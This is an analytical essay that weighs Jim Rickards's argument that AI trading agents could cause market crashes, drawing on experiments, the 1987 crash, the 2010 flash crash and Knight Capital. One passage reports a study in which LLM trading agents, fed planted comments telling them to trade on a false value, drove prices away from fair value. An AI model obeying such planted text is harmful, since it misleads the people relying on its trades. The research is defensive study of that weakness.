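# Jim Rickards's argument that AI trading could cause market crashes

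## What Rickards claims

Jim Rickards is an American lawyer, investment adviser and financial writer who edits the newsletter *Strategic Intelligence*. He held senior positions at Citibank and at Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. His publisher, Penguin Random House, describes him as the principal negotiator of the fund's rescue, which the US Federal Reserve sponsored. In *MoneyGPT*, Rickards (2024) argued that artificial intelligence could turn an ordinary fall in stock prices into a crash, and he has repeated the argument in columns and interviews up to late 2026.

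Rickards argues that AI trading could cause market crashes. He claims that AI systems built on similar data will sell at the same time, that their selling will set off more selling, and that the trading halts exchanges impose in a crash will not stop them. He also thinks that the shares of AI companies are in a bubble, but he says that is a separate matter.

### Algorithmic trading and AI trading

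Computers have traded stocks for decades. In ordinary algorithmic trading, a program buys and sells according to fixed rules or a statistical model, without using a language model. About the simplest rule is a stop-loss, which might sell a stock if it drops 2%. An AI trading agent is a program that uses an AI model to decide what to buy or sell, and it may also place the order. The model is often a large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, like the models behind ChatGPT. Nobody specifies in advance how the agent should respond to, say, an unexpected remark by a central banker. The model processes the remark along with prices and news reports, and its output depends on patterns it learned in training.

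In *When the Robots All Sell*, a column of 21 October, Rickards (2026) treats automated trading as one line of development. He starts with software that warns its user when a stock has dropped 2%. If the software sells without waiting for an answer, it becomes a stop-loss. Adding more factors and autonomy eventually leads to a hedge fund whose neural networks trade with no human involved.

Rickards is right that the line between AI trading and other automated trading is blurry, which makes it hard to say how far AI trading has already spread. In a February 2026 interview (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026), he said that more than 95% of trading on the New York Stock Exchange is automated, and that AI "is now making most of the decisions". The 95% covers all kinds of automation, most of it nothing like an LLM, and he acknowledged that this figure was old news. He gave no figure to support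 the claim about AI. In the October column, he claimed only that "some hedge funds" use AI to trade, and that the danger grows as they and others entrust more money to it.

In the column, Rickards warns of "herd behavior", but he mostly describes correlated trading, in which many traders buy or sell the same things at the same time, for whatever reason. Economists use "herding" more strictly, for a trader who ignores his own information to follow what others are doing. The machines Rickards describes don't have to track one another's trades, because the same data and news lead each of them separately to the same order.

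### The argument step by step

1. Investors hand their trading decisions to AI. Each has a good reason to, since Rickards expects the systems to improve returns at first. In the book's first chapter, which the Polish edition, Onepress' *MoneyGPT*, offers as a free sample, he suggests that clients may one day accuse fund managers of neglecting their duty if they do without AI.

2. The systems resemble one another. According to the October column, their training data come from many of the same internet pages, and they weigh the same factors, the ones that business schools and Wall Street training programmes teach. Risk managers set their stop-loss limits with the same standard tools. The news reaches all of them at once. As a result, Rickards wrote, "all of the robots are singing from the same songbook".

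3. They learn to sell first. The history of panics, which forms part of their training data, shows that whoever leaves early loses least. In an interview of November 2024, Financial Sense's *Jim Rickards on MoneyGPT* (2024), he put the lesson as "get out first, don't be the last one in line".

4. Nobody steps in to buy. A human contrarian trader, one who buys when prices have fallen and sells when they have risen, might decide that stocks had become cheap. Rickards thinks that this kind of common sense is close to impossible to program. The New York Stock Exchange also used to have specialists, dealers with the exclusive right to make the market in a particular stock and, in return, a duty to buy when sellers swamped it. They have gone.

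5. Selling causes selling. Each sale pushes the price down, and the lower price triggers the next system. Rickards's precedent is the crash of October 1987. In the introduction to the book he wrote that "the dynamic of selling causing selling remains and will only be amplified" by AI.

6. Halts only delay the fall. US exchanges have market-wide circuit breakers, rules that stop all stock trading when the S&P 500 index falls by set percentages in a day. In the words of Rickards, they "offer a time-out but not more".

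Rickards says financial panics have a long history, and he often cites the collapse of Florentine banks in the 14th century. He thinks AI makes panics faster and amplifies them.

The column and the book differ on how a crash would unfold. In the column, "the stop-loss limits are the same", so every machine would sell at the same moment. This version depends entirely on the machines being alike. In the book's first chapter, the systems begin to sell at different levels, and each round of selling sets off the next. That requires much less similarity, only that each machine has some price at which it sells and that few buyers step in between those prices. Evidence that AI traders differ from one another would therefore badly weaken the column's version but only partly weaken the book's.

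Both versions depend on the missing buyers, for which Rickards offers little evidence. Every completed sale has a buyer, so a market with "all sellers, no buyers", as he puts it, is really one in which buyers hold back until prices are much lower. To show that they would hold back, he told Financial Sense that a friend who directs floor operations at the New York Stock Exchange had warned him that it has no liquidity, meaning that nobody there could absorb heavy selling without a large move in prices. He also argued that computers lack judgment, but buying after a fall doesn't take much. A rule that buys a stock when it has dropped 10% is as easy to write as a stop-loss. Experiments can settle whether AI traders do buy after a fall, but Rickards cites none.

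### The fallacy of composition

The six steps stem from an error that Rickards calls the fallacy of composition, which is assuming that what works for one person works when everyone does it. His usual example is a fan at a sports stadium who has a poor view, stands up and can see the whole field. The people behind have to stand as well, and before long, as he told Marr (2024) in *AI And The Global Economy*, "the entire stadium is on their feet and nobody has a better view". In a crash, one investor can sensibly sell everything, wait in cash and buy back at the bottom. If all investors try it, prices collapse before most of them get out.

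The stadium example somewhat understates the problem. The first fan to stand loses the advantage as soon as the others follow, but the first seller in a market keeps it, having sold at the higher price. That gives everyone a reason to sell sooner. Rickards also compares a crash to a bank run, which is a better comparison because only the people at the front of the queue get their money.

The fallacy also applies in good times. Suppose an AI system finds a profitable trade for one hedge fund. As other funds adopt similar systems, they buy what was underpriced and sell what was overpriced until the profit disappears. By then, according to the first chapter, AI users have become the market. If they all want to close the trade at once, hardly anyone is left to take the other side.

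Rickards argues that AI trading could cause a crash without any fault in the software. The publisher's description of the book says AI will "function exactly as intended", and Rickards makes the same point in the first chapter, where he says that he is not criticising AI, which does what people built it to do. He blames the people who rely on it without understanding it and give it too much freedom to trade. He also thinks human weakness can be useful in a panic, because traders who can't face a loss put off selling and so slow the panic down. A machine that sells at the first sign of trouble protects its owner but makes things worse for everyone else. If he is right, a firm could test its trading agent thoroughly, find nothing wrong with it, and still increase the risk of a crash by using it.

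### The scenario in the first chapter

Rickards illustrates his argument with a story set on 2 December of an unnamed year. The Swiss bookseller Ex Libris reproduces the opening pages, in which a wealthy investor named Nick Mera discusses the markets with Sara, a digital assistant built on a GPT model. He tells Sara to buy $10 million of US government bonds with borrowed money. Stocks rise through the early morning.

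Meanwhile, two market manipulators in Mallorca have bet heavily against US stocks and bonds. They release a faked video in which the chairman of the Federal Reserve warns of higher interest rates, and the business channels broadcast it. (Rickards argues in the book's introduction that language models are easily misled by planted news because they give too much weight to whatever is most recent or most strikingly worded.) By 11:00 the Dow Jones index is down 3%, and the algorithms have taken over the selling. A Chinese military cyber unit that has been waiting for such a day breaks into Morgan Stanley's order system and starts selling shares of the largest companies.

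At 11:45 the market is down 7%, and trading stops for 15 minutes. Sell orders pile up during the halt. Within a minute of reopening, the market is down 13%, and trading stops again. During the second halt, the manipulators plant a press release on the Federal Reserve's website that confirms the false video. Three minutes after the next reopening, the market is down 20%, and the exchanges close for the day. By evening regulators have taken over Morgan Stanley, and Nick has only gold left because he can't access his $30 million in the bank.

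The manipulators, the Chinese unit and Nick don't know about one another. As Rickards told Financial Sense, "There's no mastermind", so the authorities have no single culprit to stop.

The story is an illustration and can't count as evidence. Rickards presents it as one of many possible scenarios, and in the February 2026 interview he remarked that "if you're doing a forecast, almost by definition you're writing fiction". It also has problems as an illustration. The market falls only after a faked speech, a large fraud and a foreign cyberattack, all in one morning, so a reader cannot tell how much of the fall the AI traders caused. Sara, the only AI system with a role throughout the plot, sells only because Nick, in alarm, orders it to. The story also includes the contrarian traders whom the argument supposes to be missing. They buy shares in large companies from the Chinese unit at low prices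 and end the day waiting for the market to recover.

### The forecast for April 2025

Rickards's scenario gives no year, so it cannot be proved wrong. In January 2025, however, Paradigm Press, which publishes his newsletter, issued a press release through GlobeNewswire (2025) announcing that he had singled out 11 April 2025 as the day when an "AI Doom Loop" could set off a historic collapse. The company gave no reason for choosing that day. It said that AI systems could deepen a crash by 20% within two hours and that another 20% would follow. The first figure appears to come from the scenario, in which the Dow loses about a fifth of its value between 10:25 and 12:18.

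This is a publisher's advertising, and the wording may not be Rickards's. But he has a commercial interest in such warnings. He sells a newsletter, which Paradigm Press has promoted with his remark that "getting ahead of a market crash" has made some of history's biggest fortunes, and he advises investors to keep 10% of their money in physical gold.

US stocks rose on 11 April 2025, with the S&P 500 gaining 1.8%. The index had lost more than 10% over 3 and 4 April, its worst two days since March 2020, because President Donald Trump had announced tariffs on 2 April on imports from most of the world. When he suspended many of them on 9 April, the index jumped by 9.5% in a day. The forecast was of a crash that AI systems would deepen within hours. The sell-off came only a week before the forecast date, but it lasted two days and followed public news that gave human investors good reason to sell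 as well.

The release also named JPMorgan's "upcoming" Moneyball as an example of "unsupervised AI trading systems". Moneyball does not trade. Fortune (2024), drawing on the *Financial Times*, described it as a pilot tool that helps the bank's human portfolio managers avoid mistakes such as selling a rising stock too soon. Kristian West of J.P. Morgan Asset Management said it shows them "how they and the market have behaved in similar circumstances". Nor was it new in 2025, as WatersTechnology's *BST Awards 2022* (2022) had already honoured it for its analysis of the biases in human analysts' earnings estimates. On generative AI more broadly, West's colleague Arezu Moghadam told Segal (2023), in *J.P. Morgan Promises Its Fundamental Portfolio Managers an AI ‘Co-Pilot’*, that analysts who learn its limits recognise that they still make the decisions.

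These are the bank's own descriptions, and managers who all consult the same tool might still end up making the same trades. That would be a version of Rickards's worry, although a person would still decide whether to place each order.

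## Whether AI traders make the same decisions

### How much trading AI controls

AI traders can cause a crash only if they control enough money. Rickards thinks they already do. *Rickards on Existential AI Risks* (Sharp, 2025) quotes him as saying that "trading has been handed over to AI". His 95% figure for automated trading doesn't show this, because automated trading is much older than LLMs. The New York Stock Exchange introduced a fully automated trading system in 2002, according to Fortune (2023), and *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) dates the first LLM trading agents to about 2022.

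A newer figure has the same problem. *AI trading is flooding Wall Street* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that the exchange was processing 1.2 trillion order messages a day, three times as many as four years earlier. Traders send a message whenever they place, change or cancel an order, so the count could have tripled because existing programs were adjusting their orders more often. It doesn't show how many trades took place or how many an AI chose.

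The answer also depends on what counts as AI. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) write that algorithmic traders already widely use Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error without a language model. They give no market share and urge regulators to collect data on the kinds of AI that investors use. Research on LLM traders is growing. Xia and colleagues counted 80 trade-issuing systems that researchers had tested on past prices, in simulations, on benchmarks or in live markets. Only 47 of the 80 reported transaction costs, which anyone trading real money has to pay.

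None of this shows what share of trading AI does, so there is no good evidence for Rickards's claim that AI already makes most of the decisions. His more modest claim, that the danger grows as funds entrust more money to AI, depends on how AI traders behave.

Officials share some of his concern. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the financial system for the G20 countries, said in 2024 that wide use of AI could make firms' models more alike and markets more correlated (Hansen and Lee, 2025, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*). An advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board gave a similar warning in December 2025.

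### Do AI traders follow the herd?

Hansen and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve system, tested AI traders for herding in the strict sense. They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino published in 2009, but replaced the original subjects, 32 finance professionals in London, with four LLMs: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

The traders deal in an asset that is worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds. Each can receive a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. Eight traders act one after another, and everyone sees the earlier trades and a price that a market maker updates after each trade. Before each trade, the participants state what they would do on a white signal and on a blue one. A trader who would buy in both cases, or sell in both, is ignoring his own information. He is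 herding if he goes along with the majority of earlier trades, and a contrarian if he goes against it.

In the first version of the experiment, traders always do best by following their own signals. The professionals traded the same way whatever their signal was in 19% of decisions, and the LLMs did so in 9.4%, always as contrarians. In the second version, the market maker suspects that most trades are random and adjusts the price slowly, so joining the crowd is sometimes more profitable. The professionals disregarded their signals in 12% of those decisions, and the LLMs never did. The professionals' figures include contrarian trades, so they herded in fewer than 19% and 12% of decisions, while the LLMs did not herd in either version.

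Hansen and Lee then tried to make the models herd. Giving them a persona, such as a professional trader trained to maximise profit, had little effect, but a prompt that said when herding was optimal worked. The models then herded in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A real fund wouldn't know when herding was optimal, but if it tuned its agents for profit, it might end up training them to herd, and Rickards's fallacy of composition would apply.

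The result is good news about herding, but it only partly answers Rickards. The experiment gave traders separate signals, so those who followed their own information often traded in opposite directions. Rickards's machines all read the same news. Suppose that every trader in the second version had received the same blue signal. The LLMs' rule was to buy on white and sell on blue in 97% of decisions, so nearly all of them would have sold, and none would have been herding. The professionals followed that rule in only 51% of decisions and would have been more divided. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI's more rational behaviour might make reactions to news more varied. Their own figures point the other way when everyone gets the same news. (They leave the effect of common models to other researchers.)

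Copies of one model can also share a mistake. When Hansen and Lee changed the colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the wrong side in every decision. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, behaved much as it had before the change. If every trader in a market had used the older model, they would all have made the same mistake at once, which would not have happened with a mixture of the four models tested. All four date from 2024 or early 2025. Better models may not be so easily confused, but they could have other weaknesses that every copy shares.

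### How similar the models are

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of Rickards's "same songbook" claim. The study gave seven LLMs the same 64 market scenarios, which varied in the gap between a stock's price and its fair value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views.

Ross and colleagues then split each trade into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between price and fair value. If a stock worth $120 trades at $100, the $20 gap is a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price towards $120. The non-corrective part is everything else, such as buying more because the price has been rising. It isn't necessarily a mistake, but it can push the price away from fair value. The researchers measured how closely the non-corrective parts matched in each of the 21 possible pairs of models.

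The more capable the two models were, the more alike they traded. Ross and colleagues measured capability with two general tests unrelated to trading. Capability and whether the models came from the same company together accounted for 48% of the variation in how alike pairs traded when capability was measured with one test, and 58% with the other. Coming from the same company made no significant difference by itself. If that holds up, funds would not gain much diversity by buying their AI from different suppliers, and their trading would become more alike as the models improved.

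The experiment tested only seven models, and the 21 pairs overlap, so they provide less evidence than 21 separate observations would. Several of the models were small and cheap, and none was among the strongest available in late 2026. The experiment also included no human traders, who might react alike too if they read the same analyst, so it cannot show whether AI traders are more similar to one another than human traders are.

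The consequences for a market follow from a short formula. Let σ² be the variance of the non-corrective part of one trader's order, which measures how much it swings about. Let ρ be the average correlation between traders, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they move in lockstep. With N traders, the variance of their average order is

Var = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As more traders join, the first term shrinks because their separate quirks cancel out, while the second term stays the same. Ross and colleagues found a σ² of 0.021 and a second term, ρσ², of 0.010, so ρ is about 0.48.

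| Number of traders | Variance with ρ ≈ 0.48 | Variance if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| Unlimited | 0.010 | 0 |

Eight of these LLMs cancel out less than half of the variance, whereas eight independent traders would cancel out seven-eighths. Adding more LLMs hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would leave about as much variance as two independent traders.

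That is a serious amount of correlation, but it isn't lockstep. If all the machines produced the same output, as Rickards claims, ρ would be 1 and the middle column would read 0.021 all the way down. The measured value is about half of that, and single orders would probably be less correlated still. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model in each scenario, which removes some of the randomness that would separate one real order from another. (The floor would not change, because random differences cancel out in a large market anyway.)

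### When similarity helps and when it hurts

Traders whose decisions are correlated don't necessarily make a market less stable, because if they are all right, they correct the price faster. Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulated market with a single asset, where AI agents traded alongside "noise traders" who bought and sold at random. The asset's fair value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through the run and fell to 90 after two thirds. In each run, all the AI agents were copies of one model, and each agent received an imprecise estimate of the fair value.

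For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to fair value as the AI share increased. With no noise traders left, the average error was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. This fits poorly with Rickards's argument, because a market made up entirely of copies of one model is the extreme case of his premise, and it priced the asset better than a more varied market. When the fair value dropped from 120 to 90, the agents' selling moved the price towards the new fair value. However, volatility also increased with the AI share.

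Unlike real traders, the agents had been told roughly what the asset was worth. In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues had each agent read eight comments per round, all of which said this estimate was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. Adding more AI agents then made prices less accurate. When AI agents did all the trading, the average error was five to seven times what it was in a market of noise traders alone. Every order the models placed had moved the price towards fair value when the commentary was harmless, but only 42% of orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, did so when it was misleading.

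This is the best experimental support for Rickards's argument, and it resembles his scenario, in which a faked video of the Federal Reserve's chairman reaches every trader at once. It also suggests that his argument requires both similar machines and something that misleads all of them at once.

The experiment also tested the models under close to the worst possible conditions. The comments were unanimous, nobody corrected them, and they included an instruction to trade on the false value, so the result partly measures how readily the models follow instructions. Real investors who saw a faked speech might see a denial within the hour. An agent that fully accepted the comments would sell until the price was about a quarter below fair value, then stop, because by its own estimate the asset would no longer be overpriced. A fall that large would be a crash in a real market, but it would have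 a limit, unlike a spiral in which each fall is a reason to sell more.

### A run on a fund

In the experiments so far, the right decision depended mainly on what the asset was worth, but in a panic it also depends on what everyone else will do. Anand and colleagues studied this kind of decision with a simulated run on an investment fund.

The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can choose to leave early or stay. Leaving pays 1. If nobody leaves, staying pays twice the strength of the economy, which ranges from 0 to 1. But the fund has to sell 1.25 of assets to raise 1 in cash, and those who stay bear the loss. At a strength of 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody leaves, 1.0 if 20 others leave, and about 0.79 if all 29 others leave. Below a strength of 0.5 it is always best to leave, above 0.77 it is always best to stay, and in between the best choice depends on how many others leave.

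Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investor. One kind used Q-learning and played the game 500,000 times, learning which choice had paid better. The other was DeepSeek's R1, an LLM that reasons in writing before it answers. The 30 LLM investors were separate runs of R1 with the same instructions.

The Q-learning investors did act alike, all leaving below a strength of about 0.56 and all staying above it. The LLMs made the same choice when the right one was obvious, but split in the middle range. They correctly calculated how many departures would make staying a mistake, but differed in their predictions of what the others would do. Some predicted that everyone would stay, some predicted that everyone would play safe, and some treated it as a 50-50 chance. So 30 copies of one model reached different decisions, even with identical instructions and the randomness setting at its minimum.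 Anand and colleagues think that tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to shift the model from one reasonable line of reasoning to another.

That counts against the argument in Rickards's October column, in which the machines all sell at once. It counts less against the version in his book, where some machines sell first and their selling sets off the rest. The LLM investors each chose only once, all at the same time, so none could react to others leaving.

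In the next variation, the fund either paid in full or collapsed and paid nothing, with the odds set so that staying was worth the same on average as before. The LLMs hardly changed their behaviour, but the Q-learning investors began to leave far too often, even when the economy was strong enough that staying was always the better choice. Each time the fund collapsed while they stayed, their estimate of what staying was worth fell. Once it was below the certain payment for leaving, they mostly left and had few chances to correct it.

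Rickards expects AI to learn from the history of panics that it should get out first. In this experiment, the AI investors trained on text about panics did not generally rush to leave, although some chose the safe option. The investors that did rush to leave were Q-learning algorithms, which had no such training and learned from their own losses. If Anand and colleagues are right that trading firms already use Q-learning widely, Rickards may be worrying about the wrong kind of AI.

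The wording of the instructions also affected the LLMs' decisions. When Anand and colleagues removed every reference to funds and investing and described only the payoffs, fewer of the LLMs chose the equivalent of leaving. The researchers suspect that financial language brings out a caution that models learn in training. If so, many models might share that caution, and it would push them toward leaving, as Rickards fears.

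### Whether machines buy a falling market

In his October column, Rickards concedes that a market of robots could be stable if the robots were as varied as people, with some more cautious than others, some following trends and some contrarian. He says they are not that varied. He also told Bernard Marr that the exchange's former specialists were expected to resist heavy selling, and he doubts that a machine would.

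But quantitative hedge funds have for decades run programs that buy stocks that have recently fallen and sell stocks that have recently risen. LLMs also buy after prices fall, sometimes too readily. In one session of Hansen and Lee's experiment, after four sales had driven the price from 50 to 15.52, one agent decided that it would buy even on a bad signal. It reasoned that the asset would still have a 30% chance of being worth 100, so it would be worth 30 on average and 15.52 was cheap. It overlooked that the other traders had probably sold because they had received bad signals too, which should have made it less willing to buy. In the simulated market of Ross and colleagues, agents with sound information also bought whenever the price was below fair value.

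The claim that machines can't buy a falling market is therefore wrong. Rickards also wrote in October that he thinks only humans can create genuinely new information, though he granted that the question is disputed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that a month later, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI. The proof is hard to reconcile with Rickards's view, but his crash argument doesn't depend on that view.

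A weaker claim, that machines which would normally buy might all stop at once, is more plausible. Misleading news could lead them to treat a low price as still too high, or they could run out of money. Ross and colleagues found that the agents in the simulated market, which began with identical portfolios, reached the limits of their cash or their holdings at similar moments, whichever model they used. Real funds have such limits too, and their lenders and risk managers can force them to sell when they would rather buy. In August 2007, many quantitative funds with similar holdings lost heavily within a few days.

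## Whether selling would feed on itself, as in past crashes

Even if many AI traders sold at the same moment, prices might fall only modestly. For the crash Rickards describes, the first round of selling would have to cause a second, and the second a third.

### The feedback loop

A small calculation shows how much depends on the strength of this effect. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose bad news lowers stock prices by 4%, and each 1% fall triggers sales that push prices down by another k%. If k is 0.5, the first 4% leads to a further 2%, which leads to a further 1%, and so on. In general, an initial fall of s grows to

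s + ks + k²s + … = s/(1 − k)

| k | Total fall after an initial 4% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 40% |
| 1 or more | No limit |

If each round of selling sets off another at least as large, prices keep falling until the sellers have nothing left to sell or new buyers arrive.

Rickards's argument depends on how many buyers remain, because buyers absorb some of the sales and so lower k. If k is 0.8 and new buyers take half of each round's sales, k drops to 0.4 and the total fall shrinks from 20% to less than 7%.

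In a real market, k also changes as prices fall. It drops as investors' stop-loss orders are used up, since each order works only once, and it rises if buyers get scared and withdraw.

### October 1987

Rickards's main precedent is 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by the banker Nicholas Brady, studied the exchanges' trading records and put much of the blame on portfolio insurance, a strategy that pension funds and other large investors used to limit their losses. They used computer models to calculate how much to sell as prices fell. Under a typical model, a 10% fall meant selling more than 20% of a portfolio.

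Portfolio insurance covered $60–90 billion of stock. The task force put the loss over the four days to 19 October at about $1 trillion, or 31% of the market. That implies US stocks were worth about $3.2 trillion before the fall, so only 2–3% of them were insured. This supports Rickards's argument, because it suggests AI would not have to manage most of the market to do damage if the money it managed followed the same selling rule.

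The fall began with ordinary news. On 14 October the US government reported a larger trade deficit than markets expected, and members of Congress proposed ending tax breaks for takeovers. By Friday 16 October the market was down 10%. Under their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. On Monday they sold another $4 billion in stock index futures, which are contracts whose value follows a stock index, and nearly $2 billion in stocks.

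The futures traded in Chicago and the stocks mostly in New York. When the insurers' selling made futures cheaper than the stocks behind them, traders called index arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold the stocks, which pushed stock prices down too. They sold $1.7 billion of stock in this way on Monday. After about 2 p.m., some of them stopped because of delays in the New York Stock Exchange's order system, and futures prices fell far below stock prices. That discount deterred potential stock buyers, and the Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes.

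Other investors also sold. A few mutual funds did so because customers wanted their money back, and one group of funds accounted for about a quarter of the New York exchange's trading in the first half hour. Hedge funds and other active traders could work out how much the insurers still had to sell, so they sold first and hoped to buy back at lower prices. The insurers' delay spread out their selling, as Rickards would expect of human hesitation, but it also gave other traders time to sell before the insurers did.

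There were buyers throughout, even on the worst day of 1987, though many of them wanted much lower prices. The task force's sample of large institutions bought $7.9 billion of stock on the New York exchange that Monday and sold $7.6 billion. Pension funds without portfolio insurance bought $1.5 billion and sold $0.9 billion.

On Tuesday the market rose, then fell again until early afternoon, when large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares. The planned buybacks totaled more than $6 billion by the evening, and the Dow closed up 102 points. This is good evidence for Rickards's view that human judgment can stop a panic. Companies could still do the same in a market full of AI traders if they had time to decide.

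#### Rickards's account of the crash

Rickards gets the mechanism wrong. In the introduction to his book, he writes that insurers had to buy put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a fixed price. In his account, the firms that sold the options protected themselves by selling stocks short, which lowered prices and led to more buying of puts.

In fact, portfolio insurance was meant to avoid the cost of buying puts. stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, written by someone who worked on the task force, explains that insurers imitated a put by selling futures or stocks as the market fell and buying them back as it rose. This matches the trading records for 19 October, when portfolio insurers sold $4 billion of futures and bought only $0.1 billion, while options traders bought about as much as they sold. Free trading in options on the S&P 100 index did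 not begin until 12:36 that afternoon.

Selling can feed on itself in both Rickards's version and the real history, because a firm that has sold puts also needs to sell more stock as prices fall. The two differ in how much warning other investors get. When many people buy puts, the price of puts rises, so anyone can see that demand for protection is high. A private rule for selling later gives no such signal, as the economist Sanford Grossman argued in a 1988 paper on portfolio insurance. The prices at which AI agents would sell could be just as hard to see, so the real history fits Rickards's argument better than his own version does.

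#### How strong the feedback was

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, did not accept the task force's explanation. The CFTC (1988) concluded that a "cascade" produced by portfolio insurance and arbitrage could explain at most a brief and limited adjustment between futures and stock prices. Its *Summary of Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) attributed the crash to a sudden change in investors' perceptions. The CFTC had some interest in defending the market it oversaw, but its point about perceptions is hard to dismiss because much of the fall in prices lasted.

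The Dow lost 769 points in the four trading days to 19 October, ending at 1,738, and later settled between 1,900 and 2,000. So roughly 500 to 600 points of the loss lasted. If that part was a response to news and the rest was feedback, k was between about 0.2 and 0.35 over the four days. This estimate is crude, because the crash itself may have made investors value stocks less, but it is far below 1.

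Over shorter periods the feedback was much stronger. The Dow dropped 11.2% in the last hour of Monday and regained most of that when it opened on Tuesday. The four-day average therefore understates the effect on investors who had to sell in that hour.

Similar models did make the crash worse, partly because so few firms ran them. Three insurers accounted for $2.8 billion of Monday's $4 billion in futures sales. Many pension funds had in effect handed their selling decisions to the same few firms. Funds that rent their AI from a few companies could end up in a similar position.

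The fallacy of composition also applies. According to the task force, portfolio insurance had encouraged pension funds to hold more stock, because each expected to sell quickly if prices fell. But together they needed far more buyers than the market had.

### The flash crash of 2010

A flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in prices that mostly reverses within minutes or hours. The best-known hit US markets on 6 May 2010. Rickards's introduction uses 1987 as its example of what an AI crash could look like and does not mention 2010. Others do make the comparison with 2010, including the finance professor Jain (2023). Jain's *Will ChatGPT-powered Wall Street end in disaster?* argues that high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within tiny fractions of a second, already use similar algorithms and that tools like ChatGPT could make the problem worse. Rickards expects AI to learn from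 past panics, but Jain worries that crashes are too rare for AI to learn much about them.

MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces a summary of the investigation by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Stocks were already falling that day because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The report did not name the company, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. Waddell & Reed said it had not meant to disrupt the market, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

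The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company had made a similar sale before, using people as well as programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took 20 minutes.

Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders first bought some of the contracts, building up a net holding of about 3,300, and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. They also passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second stretch, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. All this trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster.

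By 2:45 the futures had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes, and fewer than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained. Then the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems automatically paused futures trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise. The program kept selling until 2:51, while prices were recovering quickly, so the recovery must have come from buyers returning.

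CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause helped by giving traders time to place new orders. The official report also concluded that the pause had helped. One case cannot establish what would have happened without a pause, but it shows that a rapid price fall among trading machines can stop within seconds.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every trade in these futures that day and on the three days before. It found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices collapsed. These firms normally hold few contracts and sell quickly when they have too many. Together with slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts net, less than a tenth of what the program set out to sell, so they were never going to absorb a sale of that size.

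That left the buying to investors willing to hold the contracts for longer. During the 13-minute fall, some of these longer-term investors bought about 50,000 contracts net, ten times the usual amount, but others sold more than 80,000. Slides on the same research, also titled *The Flash Crash*, describe a group of "opportunistic traders" who bought the difference at much lower prices. Longer-term buyers then pushed prices back up.

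A second crisis hit individual stocks as the futures were recovering, and it bears more directly on Rickards's point about missing buyers. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop automatically after a sudden price move, so that staff could check for errors. When many stopped at once, some stocks had almost no buyers left. Ordinary investors' stop-loss orders then pushed prices down further, and some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from where they had been minutes earlier.

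Each firm had good reason to stop trading when its data looked wrong, so this too was a fallacy of composition. But the machines withdrew because people had programmed them to, and most resumed trading after people checked the data. By about 3 p.m. most stocks were back to normal prices. Similar safety rules made the crisis in individual stocks worse, but the fall in futures started with one badly designed program that ignored price. An AI trading agent might have avoided that fault.

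### Knight Capital and August 2007

Rickards cites a case in which a trading program went out of control. In the February 2026 interview published by The Singju Post, he said that seven or eight years earlier, Knight's system had begun "flooding the market with sell orders" and nobody could find the kill switch.

The accident happened at Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, on 1 August 2012, more than 13 years before the interview. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, so an old, unused function started running again there. In about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It both bought and sold, leaving Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and short positions of about $3.2 billion in 74 others. Knight lost more than $460 million.

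Rickards is right that the firm had no quick way to stop the orders. Its staff tried to fix the system while it was still trading, and made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that worked. The SEC described a technical failure in one firm, and similar models played no part in it. The market hardly moved, with the S&P 500 down about 0.3% on the day. The case shows how much money a faulty program can lose before people stop it, but it is not an example of selling that spreads from one machine to the next. Rickards's argument is also about AI that works as intended.

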